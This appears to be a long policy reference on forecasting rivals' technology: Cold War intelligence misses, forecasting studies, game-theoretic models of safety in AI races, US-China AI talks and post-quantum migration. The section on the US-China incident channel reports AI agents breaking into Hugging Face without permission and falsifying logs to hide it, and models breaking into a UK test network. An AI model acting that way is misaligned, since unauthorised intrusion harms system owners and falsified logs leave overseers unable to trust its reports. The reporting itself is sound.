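On 6 July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The first Soviet test came ten months before the first date and almost four years before the second. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the bomb arrived at least five years early, but the memorandum they cite doesn't support that.

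The CIA's first estimate, in October 1946, had been better, with a range of 1950 to 1953. Further analysis pushed the date towards 1953, and the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate" (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little uranium and that most of it was in poor ore with a uranium content of 1 or 2 percent. The best American-controlled ore contained 50 percent or more. The surveys missed deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were already mining by 1946.

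The CIA had evidence that the surveys were wrong. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and there was no other plausible use for so much of it. Shipping papers showed some going to a known Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs confirmed that the works could produce that much.

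That much calcium could have produced as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The CIA thought the Soviets had roughly 2,700 tons of uranium oxide, in stock and in the ground, which would have run out in little more than three years at that rate. Either the ore estimate or the inference from the calcium had to be wrong. The analysts noted in June 1947 that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because they thought the Soviets lacked the ore.

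The CIA also used the American project as its timetable, in effect forecasting how long a first mover would take. But the Soviets had the advantages of going second. They knew a bomb would work, and they could draw on published American information, German scientists and spies at Los Alamos. Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive, says espionage saved them a year or two.

Intelligence collection worked much better after the explosion. The Air Force had been flying aircraft with filters to catch radioactive dust, and on 3 September one of them detected some between Japan and Alaska. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. American laboratories confirmed the test within three weeks. On 20 September, a CIA office that had not been told of the findings issued a paper repeating mid-1953 as the most probable date.

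Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the error was only "a few months", which was close to true if he counted from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimate. The committee's chairman then read out the probable date, mid-1953. When an estimate gives both an earliest and a probable date without a probability for either, its author can choose which one to defend.

### Sputnik

The CIA forecast Sputnik fairly well, although Americans remember it as an intelligence failure. According to Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, analysts wrote in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it that year. Their article appeared in the CIA's own journal, but Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, published by an American nuclear weapons laboratory, agrees that experts expected the launch.

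The CIA did not know when the Soviet Union would launch its first satellite. In July 1957 its director, Allen Dulles, told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin even to put a probability on the timing. That month a Soviet scientist reportedly said the launch would be in September or October. On 30 September the CIA reported that another had said the satellite was still being tested. The CIA later acknowledged that it had estimated when the Soviets could launch a satellite without predicting that they would. Herbert Scoville, who had run its scientific intelligence, said in 1961 that "we guessed right, but still did not succeed".

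President Eisenhower was warned but chose not to hurry. In 1954 a CIA official urged that the United States launch the first satellite for the sake of prestige, and others repeated the advice. Eisenhower still approved a Navy rocket that would be ready a year later than the Army's alternative. He wanted to keep the satellite separate from secret missile work and to establish that satellites may pass over any country, which would later help American spy satellites.

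The United States lost little technologically by letting the Soviets go first. The first American satellite reached orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. The Army was able to launch it so soon because it had kept its own launcher available after Washington told it to stop. But nobody had prepared the public for coming second, and the Navy's first attempt had blown up on the launch pad in December. Lehman traces much of the fear that followed, including fear of a "missile gap", to the contrast between Soviet successes and American failures.

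### The missile gap

The forecasts behind the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, were far too high. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), analysts wrote in December 1957 that the Soviets could have 500 missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 launchers. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut the figure to 10–25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published. Historians usually put the true number at about four.

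American sensors could follow Soviet missile tests, so analysts knew a good deal about the missile but almost nothing about how many the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. In a note drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, head of the CIA's estimates office, wrote that the evidence was so poor that his staff "would prefer to pass over it completely". They still produced numbers because the Pentagon needed them for planning.

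The armed services filled the gap in evidence differently. In the 1960 estimate, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 and the Air Force about 200, with the CIA in between. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, because that service would build the American missiles to counter it. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, treats this interest as one cause of the overestimate and Soviet boasting as another. Khrushchev had announced in 1959 that his country was mass-producing the missiles.

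All three figures were too high, so service rivalry can't be the whole explanation. The analysts all assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile steadily once they had it, and so treated an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce as a forecast of what Soviet leaders would do. But the first Soviet ICBM was unwieldy and needed huge launch facilities, and the leaders seem to have decided in 1958 to build only a few and wait for the next model.

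They also reasoned that failing to find launch sites didn't prove there were none. That was correct in 1959, when American U-2 spy planes had covered only a small part of the country. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights, and by the summer of 1961 satellites had covered enough of the country to settle the question. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Yet estimates within the American government that summer ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to State Department records.

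### DeepSeek's R1

Langan Riekhof and Lin use DeepSeek's R1 as their main example of a modern technological surprise. It shocked Washington's policymakers but not, they say, most AI researchers, because papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. DeepSeek had released a preview of it in November 2024 and published a detailed paper on its predecessor, V3, in December. The company was publishing its own methods, so collection was hardly a problem, but officials didn't talk often enough to the people who were reading them.

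The second error was to assume that good AI needs the best chips. Export controls had left DeepSeek with Nvidia's H800, which has slower chip-to-chip connections than the version sold elsewhere, but its engineers wrote software that worked around this weakness. Programmers had long known how to tailor software to particular hardware, but had done so less as chips got cheaper and faster.

The claim about researchers is plausible but hard to check, because few of them had put a date or a probability on a Chinese reasoning model before it appeared, and it is easy to say afterwards that one expected it. Washington's assumption was also less wrong than the reaction to R1 implied, since a chip shortage did keep Chinese models behind. Some officials and many investors went from wrongly thinking China couldn't compete to wrongly thinking it had caught up.

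### What accuracy studies have found

Famous cases can't provide a success rate, because people write histories of surprises but rarely of forecasts that came true. Several researchers have instead scored batches of old forecasts.

*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army's research laboratory, assessed forecasts that various authors had made in the 1990s about the armed forces of 2020. Experts used public information to judge how far each forecast had come true. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and much more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon or vehicle.

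Richard Albright (2002) found similar results when he reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were very likely to appear by 2000. His panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications. Those fields were easier to predict because of steady trends, especially in the cost of computing.

Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) compared methods across a larger and more varied set of forecasts. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and calculations from past data were best at predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too early as too late.

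In 2018, Kott published a picture of ground warfare in 2050 that included a rapid spread of drones. According to the National Academies, he later said his only mistake was that it happened sooner than he had thought. He correctly predicted the spread of drones but was off by decades on its timing, which is what a fast follower most needs to know.

These studies are encouraging about predicting technology in general, but they are less informative about predicting a rival's progress. A forecast that armies will have small drones by 2020 comes true whoever builds them, whereas the CIA in 1948 had the much narrower task of predicting when one secretive government would finish one device.

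### Machines that read and crowds that bet

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, has tried two ways to improve on individual experts. The first was its FUSE programme, which began in 2011 and funded software that looked for emerging fields in scientific papers and patents in several languages. In one project, Kathleen McKeown and colleagues (2016) tried to predict which new technical terms would become important, using the full text of 3.8 million articles and basic records, such as authors and citations, for 48 million. The full text produced better predictions, even though it covered far fewer articles. An agency that only counts Chinese papers therefore misses the more useful evidence.

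Such software misses work that nobody publishes, and a term can become popular even when the technology behind it doesn't work.

The second way was to pool many people's judgments. In the ACE programme, from 2011 to 2015, research teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to hundreds of questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, beat a control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). It trained its volunteers, put them in teams and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with good records.

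Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research found in 2022 that these volunteers did about as well as professional analysts with access to classified information when both groups used betting markets. That is still impressive, but the popular claim that the volunteers beat the analysts by 30 percent compares the project's best method of combining forecasts with a betting market among the analysts. Much of the reported advantage therefore came from the method used to combine the forecasts.

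ACE's questions were mostly political and usually closed within a year. IARPA therefore also paid George Mason University to run SciCast, a market for forecasts about science and technology. Its questions were linked, so a bet on one advance also moved the odds of others that depended on it. This design suits technology, where one result often makes another possible. But the market closed in 2015 after less than two years of public operation, which was too short to test the forecasts that matter most to a defence ministry.

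AI systems have now caught up with good human forecasters on short-range questions. In December 2026, Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus reported on a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, using questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, too little to distinguish from luck, compared with 20 points a year earlier. An agency could use such systems to update thousands of forecasts a day, which no human team could do. But the systems would still have only the evidence the agency gave them, and in 1959 that would not have included the missing launch sites.

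Forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters with excellent records and AI specialists when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The forecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of its happening by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. It happened in July 2025. In 2026, models broke into a test network that the UK AI Security Institute had expected to withstand them all year.

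### Frontier research as a source of warning

If specialists notice an advance sooner than generalists, a country that stops doing frontier research will lose some of its ability to see what rivals are doing. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a company learns to recognise and use others' discoveries by doing its own research. Lehman applies the idea to governments. He wants the United States to pay for risky research at the frontier of each important field partly so that it can judge what others might achieve.

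The four cases offer some support for this. Laboratories could identify the Soviet bomb from a little dust because researchers had collected debris from American tests. The CIA's history of the missile gap attributes the error partly to the United States' limited experience with its own missiles, which left little to compare the evidence with. Researchers were also the group least surprised by R1.

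Doing research at home helps people recognise a technology abroad, but it can make them worse at imagining other ways to develop it. The CIA's forecasts of the Soviet nuclear programme are a serious example. The forecasters were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. They knew from experience what calcium was for in a bomb programme, but that experience also persuaded them that the Soviets would need the same materials and at least as much time.

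As a remedy, Langan Riekhof and Lin propose that governments ask scientists to put themselves in a rival's position and try to build something under the rival's constraints, using laboratory experiments and prototypes. Military planners have long used "red teams" to play the enemy in war games, and the proposal would extend the practice to research.

In early 2024, the US government could have given a good team about 2,000 of the weaker chips available to Chinese companies and asked it to come as close as possible to the best American model. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly that many. Officials would have learned from even a partial success that the chip limits were weaker than they believed, months before they learned it from R1. They would have learned much less from a failure, because the team might not have been good enough.

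Such a team can show only what a rival could do, so it would not by itself have prevented the mistaken forecast of a missile gap, which came from misjudging what Soviet leaders would choose to do. But a team told to plan a Soviet missile force on a Soviet budget might have asked why anyone would build hundreds of such clumsy missiles when a better one was on the way.

Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that these exercises fail when the participants know too little about the other side and end up acting as they themselves would. Speakers at a 2010 symposium on technological surprise, summarised in the National Academies' *Considering Surprise*, raised the same concern. Attempts to understand the other side can also go wrong. Admiral James Hogg, one of the speakers, said that Westerners solve problems deductively and that Muslims and Asians do so inductively, which is too broad a generalisation to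 help an analyst predict what a particular laboratory in Hangzhou will do next.

A follower that wants to know when to move must still pay for some research of its own. It needs a few capable teams with enough equipment to test what rivals publish. This costs far less than leading, but good researchers may not stay long in a laboratory whose job is to repeat other people's work.

### Other ways to improve foresight

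Langan Riekhof and Lin also recommend more familiar methods, such as writing down the assumptions behind a forecast. This might have corrected the 1948 estimate, because the prewar uranium surveys would have been at the top of the list. They propose an official contrarian inside the policy staff as well as among the analysts, which is useful because the warnings about Sputnik reached the president and changed nothing. For the same reason, they want reviews of surprises to examine why leaders had no plan. Reviews that look only for failures of warning let leaders blame the intelligence agencies.

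Scenario exercises and constant scanning of papers and patents are harder to assess. The National Academies committee encountered two views of them. One is that imagining the future can guide what an army buys. The other is that every such picture will be wrong, but the exercise makes people readier to adapt. The committee found no substantial evidence that the US Army had connected its studies of the future to its research programme, so the Army was getting little of either benefit.

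### The case for resilience

The National Academies conclude that a country can reduce the risk of technological surprise but not remove it. If so, governments might do more good by moving some of the money they spend on prediction to recovering quickly from surprises. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the investor Warren Buffett's rule that predicting trouble doesn't count unless you prepare for it.

Responding faster to a rival's new weapon can reduce a country's exposure more than getting earlier warning of it. Suppose a country needs 24 months to respond, and its analysts give six months' useful notice in half of all cases. It is then exposed for 21 months on average. If the analysts double their notice to 12 months, still in half of cases, the average falls to 18. If engineers instead cut the response time by six months, it falls to 15. The faster response helps in every case, including when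 the warning never comes or nobody believes it.

The United States sped up Polaris, its submarine-launched missile, without needing a forecast of how many missiles the Soviets would have. The Pentagon made the decision three months after Sputnik. Engineers cut in two an attack submarine that was already under construction and inserted a section with 16 missile tubes. Lehman says this put the first boat on patrol in 1960, whereas a new design would have taken until 1965 or later. The speedup depended on having submarines in the country's shipyards and a new, lighter warhead from its weapons laboratories.

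Preparing for a technology is sometimes worthwhile regardless of when it arrives. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, and a rival can store intercepted messages now to read later. Governments can change their encryption and plan for the exposure of old secrets without knowing when such a computer will be built.

A government can't prepare equally well for every technology. If it keeps spare factories, trained engineers and stocks of parts in 20 fields, it pays for all 20 but may need only two. It has to guess which two, and the accuracy studies suggest that experts are reasonably good at that sort of question even when they get the timing wrong. Some responses also can't be hurried much. A country without chip factories would need years to build them even if it had rehearsed its response well, so it must either act on an uncertain forecast or accept the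 lag.

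## Does knowing where rivals stand make a race safer?

Better information about a rival helps a government decide when to act. If the technology is so dangerous that one country's accident harms everyone, that information can also change how carefully both countries work. A government that learns its rival is just behind may skip safety tests to stay ahead.

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced this choice. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations made this look very unlikely, but some physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945. The physicists went ahead partly because they feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb, but in 1947 he said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

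### Speed, safety and luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents the best-developed model of this trade-off. Two states compete to build a powerful weapon or AI system. Each has a fixed capability, x, which reflects factors such as its wealth, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

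A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The term η (eta) is enmity, or how much each state would mind losing to the other. When η is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Research involves luck, so the better performer doesn't always win. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, both states are equally likely to win. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 2, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20. Cutting corners gains more in a decisive race, so the risk of disaster generally rises with m.

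The bomb project became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It then spent far more on building the bomb and less on safety relative to speed.

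### What each side knows

In one of the three situations Emery-Xu and colleagues compare, neither state knows even its own capability. Both then choose the same level of safety, and both are reluctant to cut corners because neither can tell whether it needs to. This race is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own capability.

A state that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. A strong state can be careful because it expects to win anyway. The worst outcomes come when both states are weak, because whichever one wins will have been reckless.

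If each state knows both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The reasoning is simplest when m is so large that the better performer always wins. In that case, the laggard will cut its safety until winning is worth no more to it than losing, which happens when its safety is 1 − η times the leader's. To stay ahead even then, the leader must lower its safety to the gap divided by η. If the gap is larger than η, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

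When η is 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero if the gap is 0.9 or more, 50 percent if it is 0.45, and 90 percent if it is 0.09. Disclosure therefore makes the race safer if rivals learn that they are far apart and more dangerous if they learn that they are close.

Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. In the paper's main numerical example, η is 0.9 and capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.44. There, it is safer for both states to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above that. When luck matters a good deal, a tiny lead has little effect on who wins, so close rivals who know they are close soon go back to being careful. Weak states that don't know their rival's strength are slower to do so.

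The size of the effect also depends on how much capabilities can differ. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster, with η still at 0.9:

| What each state knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1.44 | Capabilities from 0 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 20% | 0% |
| Only its own | 49% | 19% |
| Both | 49% | 32% |

In the paper's example, disclosure causes harm above 6, but the harm fades at the extreme. The harm is substantial with a wider spread. As the range widens, pairs of weak rivals become rare much faster than pairs of close rivals, so secrecy gets safer more quickly than disclosure does.

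The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of gap and secrecy. They use the missile gap to show how secrecy can lead a state to race hard because it wrongly thinks it is far behind, and the case fits fairly well. They use South Africa's hidden nuclear programme to show how secrecy can keep a close race calm, although South Africa was far behind the superpowers. Their example of a close public race is the space race, where accidents mostly endangered the country that had them.

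### When a laggard waits and when it gambles

The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over many rounds. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, so a laggard may catch up. In every round, a state can deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

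Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is again enmity and is less than 1. As a simplified example, suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7e and waiting is worth −e, so it should deploy if e is more than one third. If its chance of winning were only 2 percent, deploying would be better only if e were above 0.83.

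A laggard therefore gambles when it is hostile enough and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance. If it then catches up, it can often field equally capable technology with much less risk because it understands that technology better, and in those cases the shared danger falls. In one of the paper's examples, the risk per attempt falls from 11 percent to 1 percent. A laggard that is less hostile or too weak to have a chance waits, and the danger rises as it gets closer to the leader.

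This seems to contradict the finding that close races are dangerous, but the two models make different assumptions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, either state can win in any round however much the other knows, so a small lead has little effect on who wins. That resembles an indecisive race in the other model, where close rivals are also fairly safe. Being able to wait for a safer version also reduces the danger.

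Their model also implies that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, states always deploy the riskiest version available if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent, and hold back if it is above 20 percent. Research that cut the risk from 22 percent to 16 would make each deployment safer but lead states to deploy, raising the overall risk of disaster. With greater enmity, states would deploy even at the higher risk, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

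### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader might be able to persuade a laggard not to race by sharing knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. In return, the laggard does no research towards the dangerous breakthrough. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

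Paying a laggard not to race would often work less well than sharing knowledge with it. The laggard would fall further behind every year until the leader no longer needed to pay, and it would refuse the deal because it could foresee this. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again.

When the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the deal may hold only if the lead is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. The deal can hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, for instance when the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents would be very harmful.

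The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy if they promise not to build a bomb. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could make them. The treaty is only part of the reason so few have them, since many of the others are protected by an ally's weapons. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb.

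The bargain would be hard to apply to AI. If the forecasts of automated AI research by 2027 are roughly right, the breakthrough is close. Chinese developers also already learn a lot from American models through distillation and published research, so the United States has less to offer. It could offer things that distillation can't supply, such as chips or help with safety testing, but its policy is to restrict chips.

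### What this means for a country that trails

Fast followers aim for a short lag, but in a decisive race a shorter lag is more dangerous. In the extreme version of the first model, a follower that halves the gap also halves the leader's safety. An accident would hurt the follower as much as the leader, so the follower may be better off trailing by a little more than it has to, provided the leader knows and believes it. The follower can therefore gain by showing its weakness, whereas in the model of holding back a leader gains by hiding its strength.

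Catching up is safer if the race is less decisive or if the follower would otherwise gamble. A country that copies the leader's safety methods along with its technology is also less likely to cause an accident than one that copies only the technology.

This complicates an intelligence agency's job, because publishing an estimate that the race is close has different effects from telling ministers privately. A published estimate also reaches the rival, and each government then knows that the other has read it. If the estimate is wrong, it can create the close race it describes. The July 2026 headlines that China had caught up with the United States in AI could have this effect, although better measurements still showed a lag of months.

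Publishing nothing isn't safe either, since a government left to guess may wrongly believe it is far behind, as Washington did over Soviet missiles. Nor can an agency publish only when the gap is wide, because others would infer from its silence that the race was close. It would do better to publish on a fixed schedule, estimate the gap as a range of months rather than a rank, and say how much it thinks a lead of that size would matter. Ministers who believe a three-month lead is decisive will react quite differently to a three-month gap from those who think it matters little.

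### Which assumptions fail for AI

In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. Several assumptions in these models fit AI badly.

- **Capabilities are fixed and easy to compare.** In AI they change within weeks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. Two governments could read the same results and each conclude that it was ahead. The case in which both sides know both capabilities may therefore never quite arise.
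- **Followers learn nothing from leaders.** The first model leaves out copying. In AI, the evidence that shows how good a model is may also help others to build one, which gives a leader another reason for secrecy.
- **There is one prize and one accident.** AI companies release new models all the time, and accidents happen long before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues did extend their model to let the loser's carelessness count as well. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and the race becomes more dangerous.
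- **Each state chooses its own level of safety.** In the United States, companies make most of these choices, and they are racing one another as well as China.
- **A disaster is at most somewhat worse than losing.** Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption and let an uncontrolled superintelligence cost more than victory is worth. If both states think the cost high enough, both pause out of self-interest. When they are nearly level and fear it less, both race. In between, there are cases where the leader pauses and the laggard keeps going, which is what opponents of pacing American AI expect China to do.

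The most important unknown is how decisive the AI race is. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that public knowledge helps in the early stages of a technology, when progress is uncertain, and noted that experts thought transformative AI was decades away. Forecasts are much shorter now, and developers can predict fairly well how much more compute will improve their models. If AI research is about to speed itself up, a small lead could matter much more than it did in 2023, and the case for openness would be weaker.

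### What the US-China channel would reveal

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and revived them in 2026. After a summit in Beijing that May, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would set up a protocol on keeping advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

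Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Each government would learn something about how careful the other is, but little about how far ahead it is. In a decisive race, it is better to learn how careful a rival is, because a government that can see its rival testing properly has less reason to skip its own tests. But each side would have to believe what the other told it, and nothing announced so far provides for inspection.

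The incident channel could reveal more. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. This had already happened in the United States, where nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. A frank report of such a break-in would explain what went wrong and what the agents could do. If an unreleased model was responsible, the rival would learn something about it that public tests miss.

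Companies will be reluctant to report incidents, both for that reason and to protect their reputations. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026)). Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. A high threshold, such as an AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital, would protect more secrets, but it would exclude near misses, which reveal the most about how carefully the other side is working.

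## How can a government decide whether to lead or follow in a given technology?

The arguments for and against following are largely about timing, and a government can reduce them to one comparison for each technology. Following is safe when

time to notice + time to match or counter < time until the rival's gain is permanent

All three times are measured from the day the rival has a working version. The test is a calculation devised for this reference, not an official method, and its results are only as accurate as the guesses used in it.

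The time to notice ends when decision makers accept the evidence, which may be long after an analyst first reports it. It can be negative if spies or published papers reveal a project before it succeeds. The time to respond ends when the match or counter is in use, so some conditions that prolong a lead, such as scarce inputs and difficult reorganisation, also delay the response. A gain is permanent if catching up later would not reverse it. Reading a country's secrets or conquering its territory is a permanent gain, but taking a larger share of a market usually isn't.

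Suppose a country needs two years to respond to a rival's advance, and the rival needs one year to make its gain permanent. If the country learns of the advance on the day it happens, it will be too late. The country would have to learn of the project more than a year before the project succeeded, or find a quicker response.

### Quantum computers and encryption

Encrypted connections usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key. The most common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly.

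No country has shown that it has such a machine. The largest quantum computers listed in *Quantum Horizon* (2026) have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Physical qubits are so error-prone that engineers must combine many into one reliable "logical" qubit.

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break encryption have fallen much faster than the machines have grown. A 2022 estimate was 317 million physical qubits to break an elliptic-curve key within an hour. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, cut that to fewer than 500,000 qubits running for minutes. In October the French company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 qubits could break a standard RSA key in three days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*. That estimate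 assumes "cat qubits", which are designed to suppress one kind of error, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's.

None of these numbers is firm. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculated the requirement for RSA using measured error rates. Its middle estimate was 4.6 times the conventional one, and its 90% uncertainty range spanned a factor of about forty.

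A country cannot protect its secrets from another country's quantum computer by building its own. It could use the machine to read other people's messages, but that benefit shrinks as others replace their encryption. A country that has already replaced its own encryption can therefore let several others build the machine first. The United States has still chosen to compete. eWeek's *Trump Launches New Quantum Initiative, Targets Research Breakthroughs by 2028* describes a June 2026 order, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), which directs agencies to help deploy a quantum computer for scientific research by 2028.

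A country that waited for news of a code-breaking machine before changing its encryption would probably act too late, because the machine's owner would have every reason to hide it, as Britain hid the Bombe for three decades. Researchers have started to hold back results too. Babbush and colleagues argued that their field should stop publishing the details of better attacks, and withheld their own. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the method exists without learning what it is. The secrecy gained little time, because by June an independent group had openly published a method that needs comparable resources, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

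#### Mosca's inequality

The rival can also start before it has a machine, by recording encrypted messages now and reading them later. Mosca's inequality, which the mathematician Michele Mosca set out in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), shows when this becomes a problem. Let x be the number of years a secret must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until a code-breaking machine exists. If

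x + y > z

then some secrets will be exposed while they still matter. The last message sent under the old encryption leaves in year y and must stay safe until year x + y.

The best available evidence on z, the time until a code-breaking quantum computer exists, is a survey of 26 experts. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* puts the chance of such a machine at 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within fifteen.

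Official dates are available for y. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, gives civilian agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most sensitive systems agree on keys. Combining that date with the survey gives these risks for a message sent just before the change.

| Secret must last | It must stay safe until | Chance that the machine exists by then |
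|---|---|---|
| 5 years | End of 2035 | 28–49% |
| 10 years | End of 2040 | 51–70% |

Weapon designs and the names of secret agents can matter for much longer than ten years. The inequality probably already holds for such secrets, and no deadline can protect what a rival has already recorded, though faster replacement stops the recordings from growing.

The same systems have until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures, which prove that a message or a software update is authentic. The extra year is reasonable because a forger needs the machine at the time of the forgery. For signatures, x is therefore roughly zero, and it only matters whether y is shorter than z. The White House budget director's plan, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), gives all remaining systems until 2035.

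Some specialists think these dates are too late. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Energy Department, called 2031 "way too late". The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda is planning for 2029.

Moving early is also risky because the new encryption is young. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that in 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standard, in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer. Agencies can guard against a repeat by using old and new encryption together, so that an attacker must break both. Vought allows this but warns that it is complicated and expensive. It still seems worthwhile for an agency that starts early, since a flaw in the new system would then leave it no less secure than it is today.

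### Hypersonic missiles

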